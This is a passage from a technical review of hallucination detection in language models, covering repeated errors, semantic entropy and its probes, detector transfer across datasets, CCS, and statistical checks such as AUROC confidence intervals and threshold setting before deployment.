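Tan and colleagues also counted errors in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Errors that varied became much rarer as the models grew, but the number of repeated errors stayed roughly level or rose slightly. Repeated errors therefore made up a growing share of the total.

A more accurate model's errors can be harder to detect from disagreement. Suppose a small model makes 10 repeated errors and 40 others per 100 questions, while a larger one makes 10 of each. Repeated errors make up 20% of the small model's errors and 50% of the larger model's, so the highest possible AUROC for a detector based on disagreement is 0.90 for the small model and 0.75 for the larger one.

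*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) provides some evidence from a more capable model, GPT-4.1, tested on a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions called GPQA. Across several groups of runs under different conditions, the model was confidently wrong in every group for 28% of the questions and in at least one group for 50%. Some of this agreement came from the position of the options. When the researchers shuffled them, GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content as before for only 56% of questions. A few questions also appeared to be ambiguous or to have the wrong official answer.

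The best evidence suggests that reasoning before answering makes a model's errors more repetitive. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, turned a reasoning mode on and off without changing the model's weights. In all ten comparisons, which covered five benchmarks and 74,944 samples, two wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. The increase remained in all nine comparisons limited to problems the model got wrong in both modes, so it was not simply due to reasoning solving the easier problems. On questions with unlimited possible answers, reasoning cut the number of different answers to 43–65% of the number without it.

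*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) suggests the opposite. The study added misleading details to tasks from a graduate economics exam and ran each task five times. Models without a reasoning mode tended to repeat the same wrong answer, while reasoning models were more likely to change their answers between runs. However, the models can differ in many ways besides reasoning, so Althoubi's comparison isolates the effect of reasoning better, though its results may not apply to errors caused by misleading questions.

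More reasoning can also make a model more confident in its mistakes. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) examined questions that models got wrong at every reasoning setting. Going from the lowest setting to the highest raised calibration error by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 2 points for a Claude model.

### Errors that depend on the wording

A model can answer a question consistently under one prompt and differently under another. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six. When they asked the same questions after an irrelevant introduction, such as a child's request for help with a school project, the model sometimes gave a wrong answer.

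The researchers measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by that token's lead over the second most likely token, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain. This range doesn't estimate how common such errors are in ordinary use, because the researchers chose introductions that caused mistakes and excluded questions the model could not reliably answer.

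Training Mistral to follow instructions made it more certain of its errors. About a fifth of the original model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-trained version's had one of at least 0.9. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model was about as certain of its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more so.

Kim and colleagues varied the wording more widely. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B 30 paraphrases of each question, along with different instructions and sampling settings, and sorted the questions that the models initially got wrong into three groups:

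- Recoverable errors (their semantic illusions): some version of the question produced the right answer.
- Persistent errors (their confabulations): the model was always wrong and never expressed uncertainty.
- Expressed uncertainty: the model was never right but at least once said that it was unsure or did not know.

With ordinary instructions, 62% of the questions led to recoverable errors, 36% to persistent errors and 2% to expressed uncertainty. Adding an instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know" changed these shares to 64%, 4% and 32%. If invited to, the model would therefore express uncertainty on most of the questions that had led to persistent errors.

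The next table shows how seven uncertainty-based detection methods scored the three groups. The last two columns use the groups formed with the additional instruction.

| Group | Mean score | Missed | Mean score, "I don't know" invited | Missed, "I don't know" invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable errors | 0.43 | 36% | 0.42 | 36% |
| Persistent errors | 0.54 | 34% | 0.42 | 50% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 0.61 | 23% | 0.57 | 31% |

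The methods gave their highest scores to answers that expressed uncertainty. Kim and colleagues do not count these as hallucinations, so they conclude that the methods mostly detect something else. An error detector should still score these answers highly, because they are wrong. But a single overall AUROC can hide how poorly a detector performs on errors where the model expresses no uncertainty. The methods also varied widely, so the averages are a poor guide to any one of them.

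A model can make a persistent error without repeating the same wrong answer. If it gives a different false birthday each time, for example, a detector based on disagreement among its answers can catch the error. This may explain why the methods missed persistent errors no more often than recoverable ones until the researchers invited "I don't know" as an answer.

The best signal depended on the type of error. Signals based on the model's stated uncertainty worked best for errors where the model expressed uncertainty and worst for persistent errors. Among the uncertainty-based methods, those that used internal states detected persistent errors best. Each group contained only a few methods, so the evidence that internal states help is tentative.

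### When the questions change

In tests by Dubanowska and colleagues, ReDeEP ranked answers on Dolly no better than chance when its settings came from RAGTruth. On RAGTruth, using settings from Dolly lowered its AUROC only from 0.75 to 0.72. The drop may be small because a detector can score well on RAGTruth by telling the tasks apart, which it may still do with different settings. The failure on Dolly would be easy to overlook because ReDeEP caught 87% of the hallucinations with settings from either dataset. Its threshold was so low that it could do this without ranking answers better than chance.

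Scores with no tuned settings can also depend on the subject. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, tested three scores on Llama 3.1 8B. The hidden score measures the volume spanned by the hidden states of a text's tokens. If H is the matrix with one row for each of the m hidden states, and λ₁ to λ_m are the eigenvalues of HHᵀ, then

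hidden score = (1/m) Σ ln λᵢ

A larger volume is supposed to indicate an error. Matrix entropy measures how evenly the hidden states spread over directions, and the attention score measures how strongly each token attends to itself. The table gives the AUROC for answers with large numerical errors.

| Score | Multiplication | Historical dates | Counting words | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
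| Hidden score | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Attention score | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Combining the subjects lowers the AUROC because typical scores differ more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. Suppose wrong and right answers score 1 and 2 in multiplication, 11 and 12 in history, and 21 and 22 in counting. The AUROC is 1 within each subject, but a right multiplication answer scores below every wrong answer in history and counting. If each subject has equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the combined AUROC is 6/9, or 0.67. On RAGTruth, however, combining the tasks improved the detectors' results because the tasks had different error rates.

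To correct for the subject, Yeats and colleagues compare each answer with altered versions of itself. They change the number in the answer by −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5, then compute the score f for each version. If the six scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the normalised score is

f* = (f − μ) / σ

All seven versions answer the same question, so the subject's typical score largely cancels out. With the three subjects combined, AUROC for the smallest errors rose from 0.56 to 0.96 for the hidden score, from 0.55 to 0.96 for matrix entropy and from 0.55 to 0.89 for the attention score.

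These gains come from an easy test. The researchers made the wrong answers by changing correct numbers, so altering a wrong answer again could restore the correct one. When a model makes its own mistake, the wrong number may score as more natural than the right one, and normalisation would then make the error look correct. Yeats and colleagues also reported each score at its best layer, and finding that layer requires labels. Answers that aren't numbers, such as names, would need another way of generating alternatives.

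The type of error can also reverse a score's ranking. When a response repeated itself with contradictory answers, the hidden score had an AUROC of 0.03 with all subjects combined, while matrix entropy had an AUROC of 1.00. When a response stopped too early, the hidden score's AUROC was 0.83 and matrix entropy's was 0.39.

A change to the model's settings can have the same effect. Althoubi found a case where a high answer probability indicated a right answer with reasoning off but a wrong one with reasoning on. A company that switched on reasoning without rechecking its detector could reject the answers most likely to be right.

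### Clustering mistakes and answer length

Semantic entropy can be wrong even when the model's answers follow the expected pattern, because the second model that groups them by meaning can make mistakes. If ten answers all mean the same thing but the second model splits them into two groups of five, the entropy is 0.69 instead of 0. The second model can also merge answers that differ. If it treats KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D as the same drug target, the sotorasib answers form groups of nine and one, and the entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.33. If both mistakes happen, the detector rates the question whose answers all agree as riskier than the one whose answers differ.

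If the second model wrongly separates two equivalent answers 5% of the time, and these mistakes are independent, it has a 37% chance of making at least one mistake in the nine comparisons between ten such answers. Any such mistake raises the question's score above 0. The second model has its own training data, so it may make more mistakes on technical or unusually long answers. Distribution shift can therefore make semantic entropy less reliable, even if the method never uses an answer marked right or wrong.

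Scores based on answer probabilities depend on answer length. The usual estimate of plain entropy averages −ln P(s|x) over the sampled answers s. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a 10-token answer contributes 0.51 nats and a 60-token answer contributes 3.08. A threshold chosen on short answers would therefore reject most long ones. If wrong answers are usually longer than correct ones in one dataset and shorter in another, the score can rank wrong answers as more suspect in the first and less suspect in the second.

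Dubanowska and colleagues cite Santilli and colleagues, who showed that uncertainty scores correlate with answer length and that this distorts evaluations. For example, if the program that marks answers tends to reject long ones, a detector that tracks length will appear to detect errors.

### What Contrast-Consistent Search finds

Dubanowska and colleagues cite a 2023 critique of CCS in which Farquhar and co-authors argue that the method's consistency conditions are not enough to identify truth.

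The conditions are so weak that a probe can meet them with random answers. If a coin toss decides the answer to each of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, a probe that calls the chosen statement true and the other false has a loss of 0, just like a probe that identifies the truth. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, and a linear probe with 4,096 weights can usually reproduce almost any of them, since the 1,000 pairs supply only 2,000 hidden states. Subtracting the average hidden states of the "Yes" and "No" statements rules out answering "Yes" every time or "No" every time, but little else.

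Using more questions makes random answers harder to fit, but it does not rule out a systematic alternative to truth, such as agreement with an opinion in the prompt. A low loss is therefore not evidence that CCS has found truth.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* groups similar pairs and normalises their hidden states within each group before fitting the probe, which reduces the influence of prominent but irrelevant features. This makes truth easier to find, but the loss still cannot distinguish truth from any other consistent property that remains.

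## Remedies that have been tested, and how to check a detector before use

Supervised detectors can learn patterns in their training questions that don't hold elsewhere, and detectors based on disagreement miss errors that a model repeats. Researchers have tried to correct these faults by changing what a detector learns to predict, which questions it learns from, how many labels it needs and which signals it combines. Some tests of these remedies change only the dataset between training and testing, while others also change the topic or the task.

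### Predicting semantic entropy instead of correctness

A semantic entropy probe is a linear probe, like an accuracy probe, but it predicts whether the model's answers to a question have high or low semantic entropy instead of whether an answer is correct. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) have the model answer each training question once, always picking the most likely token, and store a hidden state from that answer. The model then answers ten more times at temperature 1. A program computes the discrete semantic entropy of those ten answers and splits the questions into high- and low-entropy groups, at the threshold that minimizes variation within the groups. A logistic regression learns to predict the group from the hidden state. Training requires no answers marked right or wrong, and the probe can assess a new question without repeated answers.

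To test the probes on unfamiliar questions, Kossen and colleagues trained each one on one of four datasets (TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and BioASQ) and tested it on the other three. They did this for six combinations of model and answer length, using models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The probes' average AUROC was 0.02 to 0.11 higher than that of accuracy probes trained on the same datasets. When the test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions, the AUROCs of the two kinds of probe were within 0.03 of each other. The datasets differ in topic, especially BioASQ, which covers the life sciences, but all four consist of short factual questions, so the gain may not extend to mathematics or summaries.

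Kossen and colleagues suggest that an accuracy probe may learn which subjects the model is bad at in one dataset, whereas uncertainty about meaning is a property of the model itself. Later experiments by Yax and colleagues support this, because their detectors followed output consistency on unfamiliar subjects even though they were trained to predict accuracy. A semantic entropy probe is trained to predict consistency from the start, so it learns fewer patterns that fail on new subjects.

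These probes can still learn shortcuts. BioASQ contains many yes-or-no questions, which have low semantic entropy because few different answers are possible. Kossen and colleagues found that a probe for Llama 2 7B could predict semantic entropy well on BioASQ just by recognising such questions. To test whether a probe responds to real changes in uncertainty, they added a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. This raised the model's accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although its training questions had no passages. An irrelevant passage of the same length would have been a useful control, since a longer prompt might lower the predictions by itself.

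A probe trained to predict semantic entropy also shares its main weakness. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the question gets the same low-entropy label as questions the model answers correctly. Even a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly could not achieve a higher AUROC than semantic entropy itself.

Some benchmarks use the name "semantic entropy probe" for a different method. In OpenHalDet, it is a logistic regression that Li and colleagues fitted to answers marked right or wrong. That makes it an accuracy probe, so its results there are not evidence for or against the remedy.

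### The cost of not sampling

Kossen and colleagues found that their probes came close to semantic entropy on new datasets but did not match it. In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026), Phillips, Wu and colleagues measured the gap on familiar questions for seven models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used TriviaQA and a subset of MMLU, a test of academic subjects, limited to questions that make sense without multiple-choice options. All the trained detectors read the hidden state at the end of the question. The table gives the average AUROC.

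| Detector | What it learns from | Extra answers per new question | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Nothing | 32 | 0.804 | 0.663 |
| Semantic entropy probe | Semantic entropy | None | 0.759 | 0.628 |
| Accuracy probe | Answers marked right or wrong | None | 0.771 | 0.679 |
| Spread of sampled answers | Nothing | 32 | 0.699 | 0.647 |
| Semantic self-distillation | Sampled answers | None | 0.708 | 0.623 |

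Replacing repeated answers with a probe therefore cost 0.045 on TriviaQA and 0.035 on MMLU.

Semantic self-distillation, the method in the last row, predicts a whole distribution over meanings instead of a single number. A separate model converts each of 32 sampled answers into a vector that represents its meaning. A small network, the student, learns to predict from the question's hidden state where those vectors will lie. Its prediction q is a mixture of bell-shaped clouds, and the error score measures how widely they spread:

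H₂ = −ln ∫ q(z)² dz

For separate meanings with probabilities p_c, the same formula becomes −ln Σ p_c², where the sum is the probability that two random answers have the same meaning. For the sotorasib answers, with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, that probability is 0.46, so H₂ is 0.78. Like semantic entropy, H₂ is 0 when every answer has the same meaning.

For three of the seven models, Phillips and colleagues also tested each student on the dataset it wasn't trained on. This changes the topics and part of the task, since MMLU requires more reasoning, but the answers are still short. The table gives averages over the three models.

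| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC of transferred student | AUROC of student trained on the test dataset | Share of above-chance performance kept | AUROC of sampled spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | TriviaQA | 0.684 | 0.728 | 81% | 0.708 |
| TriviaQA | MMLU | 0.588 | 0.641 | 63% | 0.648 |

The loss of 0.05 is a much larger share of the student's ability than the loss of 0.04. In both directions, sampling answers and measuring their spread worked better than the transferred student. The experiment had no accuracy probe, so it doesn't show that self-distillation transfers better than training on marked answers.

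The student can also score an answer by how probable its meaning is under the predicted distribution. When students were tested on their own dataset, this score distinguished a model's answer from an answer to another question with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.99, but right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.62. The student had learned mainly what kind of answer to expect, such as a date for a question about a birthday, and a wrong date also fits that expectation.

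### Training on more kinds of question

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) tested broader training data for error detectors in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They used BERT, an early language model, trained on SQuAD to find answers in a passage. Their detector, which they call a calibrator, used seven numbers: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest answer probabilities. They trained it on questions from SQuAD and a second dataset, then tested it on an equal mixture of SQuAD and a third dataset. The table shows how many questions the system could answer while keeping 80% of its answers right, averaged over 20 choices of the second and third datasets.

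| Score | Share of questions answered |
|---|---|
| The model's highest answer probability | 48.2% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD alone | 53.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and a second dataset | 56.1% |
| Perfect ranking of right and wrong answers | 74.9% |

Both calibrators had the same number of training examples, so the last 2.4 points came from the variety of those examples. The gains were larger when the second and third datasets were similar, such as two that use web snippets. No dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several places. These tests changed the topics and passages, but the task was always to find an answer in a passage.

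The calibrator's advantage depended on mixing SQuAD questions with questions from other datasets. When all the questions came from SQuAD, or all from other datasets, it was hardly better than the model's own probability. An answer with a probability of 0.6 was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% of the time on other datasets. The calibrator could correct for this difference partly because passage length indicates which dataset a question came from. Without passage length as a feature, the share of questions answered fell from 56.1% to 51.7%. A detector that mainly recognises unfamiliar questions is useful for deciding when to be cautious, but it doesn't distinguish right from wrong answers among those questions.

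Kadavath and colleagues later found a similar benefit in a large language model, where training on four tasks improved detection on a fifth. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, worked on a much larger scale, with 49 datasets from 17 tasks. They trained linear probes for Llama 2 7B on 41 datasets from 14 tasks and tested them on eight datasets from the three tasks left out of training: answering short factual questions, summarising and choosing how a passage continues.

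They compared logistic regression with a simpler probe, whose weights are the average hidden state of the true examples minus that of the false ones. They also asked the model directly whether each answer was correct, with solved examples in the prompt. The table gives average accuracy, and guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference of averages | Asking the model |
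|---|---|---|---|
| Other tasks only | 69.2% | 70.5% | 64.8% |
| Also other datasets from the test task | 71.4% | 69.5% | 66.1% |
| Also the test dataset | 79.1% | 71.6% | 68.7% |

A logistic regression trained only on TruthfulQA scored 54.4% on the same eight datasets, so variety raised accuracy by about 15 points. The number of examples mattered much less, since ten from each dataset worked about as well as 800. Someone with a fixed budget for labels should therefore spread them over many kinds of question.

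The wrong answers in these datasets were not Llama 2's own mistakes. Most were wrong multiple-choice options or falsehoods written by GPT models, which can be easier to detect and may contain clues, such as writing style, that Llama 2's own mistakes lack. On XSum, a collection of news summaries, logistic regression scored 90% when its training data included XSum and 64% when it included only other tasks. Some of that difference could come from learning the style of the invented summaries.

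#### Is there a general direction for truth?

Liu and colleagues took their results as a positive sign that a model's hidden states contain one direction that separates true from false on every task. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) concluded the opposite, because its probes transferred poorly between tasks and the directions learned on different tasks were close to perpendicular.

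Both sets of results can be correct. Suppose a hidden state has one general feature that indicates truth in every dataset, and another feature for each dataset that indicates truth only there. In both dataset A and dataset B, true and false statements differ by 1 unit on the general feature and 3 units on the dataset's own feature. Probes that use the difference between the average true and false states then have the weights (1, 3, 0) for A and (1, 0, 3) for B. Their cosine similarity is 0.1, so they are almost perpendicular. If A's feature varies in dataset B for reasons unrelated to truth, that variation outweighs the general feature and A's probe does badly there. A probe that uses only the general feature, with the weights (1, 0, 0), works on both datasets.

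The same example shows why adding different datasets might help more than adding examples from the same one. A probe trained on A alone gives A's feature three times the weight of the general one, however many examples it receives. With training on 40 such datasets of equal size, the general feature keeps its weight of 1, while the weight of each dataset's own feature falls to 3/40.

Ying and colleagues found this pattern in Llama 3.3 70B. A probe trained on one kind of lying had an AUROC of 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, which means it ranked most true-false pairs in the wrong order. A probe trained on every kind of statement and lie in their collection did well on all of them. This shows that those datasets share a direction, but because all of them were represented in training, it doesn't show that the probe would detect a new kind of lie.

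### Using fewer labels

Park, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, reduced the number of labels by changing the hidden states before classifying them. After the model has written an answer, their program feeds the text through the model again and adds a vector v to every hidden state h at one layer:

h → h + λv

Here λ sets the strength of the change. The later layers process the altered states, and the program compares the final state with two reference directions, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. Training adjusts v, the Truthfulness Separator Vector, so that each answer's final state ends up close to the matching reference. The vector has only about 4,000 numbers, and removing it restores the original model.

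Training starts with 32 marked answers for TruthfulQA and 64 for each other dataset. The program then assigns provisional labels to unmarked answers, adds the 128 with the highest-confidence labels to the training set and trains again. About 95% of these provisional labels were correct on TruthfulQA and 89% on TriviaQA. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Detector | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ-Open |
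|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separator vector, 32 or 64 marked answers | 0.842 | 0.840 | 0.858 | 0.761 |
| Separator vector, all training answers marked | 0.855 | 0.872 | 0.886 | 0.780 |
| SAPLMA, all training answers marked | 0.782 | 0.837 | 0.773 | 0.628 |
| Best method without marked training answers | 0.714 | 0.802 | 0.771 | 0.627 |

The method also used 100 validation questions from each dataset. If someone marked all of those answers, the total was at least 132 labels, which is still modest.

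Park and colleagues trained the vector on TruthfulQA and tested it on TriviaQA, where its AUROC was 0.798. That is 88% of the above-chance performance of a vector trained on TriviaQA. This is one of the better transfer results for a supervised detector, though only the dataset and topics changed. SelfCheckGPT scored 0.802 on the same questions without any marked answers. The vector's advantage on new questions was therefore speed, since SelfCheckGPT has to generate several answers to each question.

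The program assigns the provisional labels so that the share of wrong answers matches the share among the marked examples, which assumes that both groups have the same error rate. With 32 marked examples, the estimate of that rate has a standard error of up to 9 percentage points. If the unmarked answers come from harder questions, their true error rate could exceed the estimate by much more than that, and the program would label some wrong answers as right.

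Srey, Wu and Luu (2025), in *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes*, replaced human labels with the model's own judgment. Their method, IRIS, has a model reason step by step about whether a statement is true and then state a probability. A small neural network learns to predict that probability from the model's hidden state at the end of the reasoning. With Llama 3.1 8B, IRIS correctly judged 90% of simple factual statements, compared with 88% when the model gave its own verdict after reasoning. On answers written by ChatGPT, the figures were 71% and 61%.

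To test transfer, the researchers trained IRIS on each of six groups of statements and tested it on the other five. Some groups differed only in topic, such as animals and cities, while others came from different datasets. The task was always to judge a short text. Accuracy fell by 3.1 points on average, but results ranged from a loss of 10.5 points to a gain of 6.0.

The gains should be interpreted cautiously because IRIS and a supervised detector both scored exactly 59.64% on the biomedical answers, as they would if each gave every answer the same verdict. If they did, a detector trained on another topic could easily do better. AUROC would have shown whether IRIS had learned to rank those answers at all.

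IRIS can also learn a model's misconceptions, because a false statement gets a high probability of being true if the model is confident in it. In one experiment, Srey, Wu and Luu had Llama write the training statements, half true and half false. One of the supposedly false statements was that Google's motto is "Don't be evil", which was Google's motto for years.

Another way to reduce labelling is to reuse labels between models. Obeso and colleagues found that probes could learn effectively from answers written by a different model. This helps when a company replaces its model, but the finding doesn't show how well the probe will work on new kinds of question.

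### Combining signals

Token probabilities can sometimes reveal an error when all the repeated answers agree. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of token probabilities and agreement between answers on seven datasets, including ambiguous questions, financial summaries and handwritten cheques. The answers came from Llama 3.3 70B and three OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini). These models are more capable than most tested in this field, but less capable than the strongest models of late 2026.

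Semantic entropy was 0 for 39% to 99% of the questions with wrong answers, depending on the dataset, because all the repeated answers to each question fell into one cluster of meaning. For some of these questions, the model gave different answers rather than repeating one error. The researchers had grouped answers by the similarity of their vectors, which can merge two answers that differ only in a date or an amount. This grouping discarded differences between GPT-5.4's answers on the financial summaries. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.49 there, while a score that used the degree of similarity between answers, without grouping them, reached 0.75.

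One combination, the gated detector, uses semantic entropy when there are several clusters and a classifier trained on token probabilities when there is only one. The two branches produce scores on different scales, so ranking questions from one branch against questions from the other is partly arbitrary. The other combination, the stacked detector, is a logistic regression that uses both signals for every question.

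A stacked detector had the highest AUROC, or tied for it, in 11 of 26 comparisons and was within 0.05 of the best method in 20. These counts somewhat overstate its performance because they use the best of three versions in each comparison. With GPT-5.4, methods that didn't train on marked answers led or tied on six of the seven datasets. Each dataset had only 30 to 200 questions, and on every dataset the best method's confidence interval overlapped with at least one other method's.

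Pawar and colleagues used seven datasets that vary in topic and task, but they tested each supervised combination only on new questions from the dataset it was trained on. The results support combining signals when marked answers from the intended use are available, but they do not show that a combination still works on questions unlike those in its training data.

The study comes from staff at the bank BNY, and some of its tasks resemble a bank's work, but it reports results on benchmarks, not from a detector in daily use. The other tests of remedies described here also used benchmarks. Anyone who wants to rely on a detector has to measure how it performs on their own questions.

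### Checking a detector before use

The first step is to hold out whole domains. If a company has marked answers about contracts, invoices and travel rules, a random split puts all three in both the training and test data, which hides any failure to transfer. The company should instead train on two domains and test on the third, repeating this so that each domain is held out once. The domains should differ in subject, the form of the answer and the steps needed to reach it, because all three affect transfer.

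Papers use "leave-one-out" for two different tests, and Kossen and colleagues use it for both: training on every dataset except the test dataset, and training on one dataset and testing on all the others. The second is usually harder because the detector is trained on less varied data. *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026) trains each supervised detector on one of six datasets and tests it on the other five. It scores the methods that need no training under the same protocol, so that both kinds are tested on comparable questions. Settings such as the layer and token must also be chosen using only the training domains. Liu and colleagues chose theirs without using the test tasks.

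Comparing the detector with two simple baselines shows whether it is worth using. The first is a topic-only rule, which gives each answer the past error rate of its topic, whatever the answer says. If the detector does no better than this rule on a mixture of topics, it may have learned only which topics are hard, as happened with RAGTruth. Computing AUROC separately for each topic would reveal this. The second baseline is a score from token probabilities, or semantic entropy if the budget allows generating several answers to each question. If this baseline does as well as the detector on the held-out domains, training on labelled mistakes has gained nothing there.

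#### How many answers to mark

The next step is to mark a random sample of answers to real questions. A sample that favoured answers the detector flagged would hide the errors it missed. Whoever marks the answers should not see the detector's scores. Marking also needs care because a correct answer may differ from the reference answer. Kamath and colleagues examined 100 answers that their calibrator had given high confidence but the marking program had marked wrong, and 62% were valid alternatives or slightly longer or shorter versions of the reference answer.

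The Hanley–McNeil formula, a standard approximation, gives the uncertainty of an AUROC of A measured on m wrong answers and n right ones:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn)

where Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A). For an AUROC of 0.70 with 50 wrong and 50 right answers, Q₁ is 0.538 and Q₂ is 0.576, so

SE² = (0.21 + 49 × 0.048 + 49 × 0.086) / 2,500 = 0.0027

The standard error is about 0.05. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 0.60 to 0.80, so the detector could be anywhere from only slightly useful to fairly good. The table gives the interval for other sample sizes.

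| Wrong answers | Right answers | Standard error | 95% interval for an AUROC of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.052 | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| 50 | 450 | 0.043 | 0.62 to 0.78 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.026 | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.016 | 0.67 to 0.73 |

Phillips and colleagues got similar values by a different method. They repeatedly drew random samples from their 1,000 test questions, and the AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.016 to 0.019 across samples.

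In the second row, the model is wrong 10% of the time, so finding 50 wrong answers takes about 500 marked answers. The extra 400 right answers narrow the interval only a little. A more accurate model therefore needs a larger sample. Comparing two detectors takes fewer answers if both score the same ones, because an unusually hard sample affects both.

#### Setting the threshold again

A threshold chosen on the training data may be wrong for the new questions even if the detector ranks the answers well. This also applies to detectors that don't use labelled training answers. Pawar and colleagues warn that the unsupervised scores they tested need careful calibration on representative data.

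The right threshold depends on how many false alarms the user can tolerate. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers a day and 100 are wrong. A threshold that flags 10% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones sends 130 answers to a reviewer, of which 90 are false alarms and 40 are errors. The other 60 errors reach the user.

A small sample gives only a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. If a threshold flags 5 of 50 right answers, the observed rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 22%. Choosing the threshold on the same 50 answers used to measure the rate also makes it look better than it is, so the user should choose the threshold on one part of the sample and check it on the rest.

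#### When to repeat the check

The check needs repeating whenever the questions, the model, its instructions or its settings change, since any of these can alter the scores. Some tests can reveal problems without labels. If a classifier can easily tell this month's questions from last month's, the questions have changed. For detectors trained on repeated answers, Phillips and colleagues recommend comparing the predicted uncertainty with the actual spread of repeated answers on held-out questions before use. A user can run the same comparison on a few hundred new questions. Neither test would detect a new mistake that the model made consistently, because the questions would look the same and the answers would agree.

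Detecting that kind of change requires newly marked answers, and small samples reveal only large drops. If the AUROC was 0.80 in the first check and 0.70 in the second, with 50 wrong and 50 right answers each time, the standard error of the difference is about 0.07. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −0.03 to 0.23, so the detector may not have become worse. Marking a few random answers every week and pooling them over several months gives a more precise estimate, but a sudden failure then takes longer to discover.
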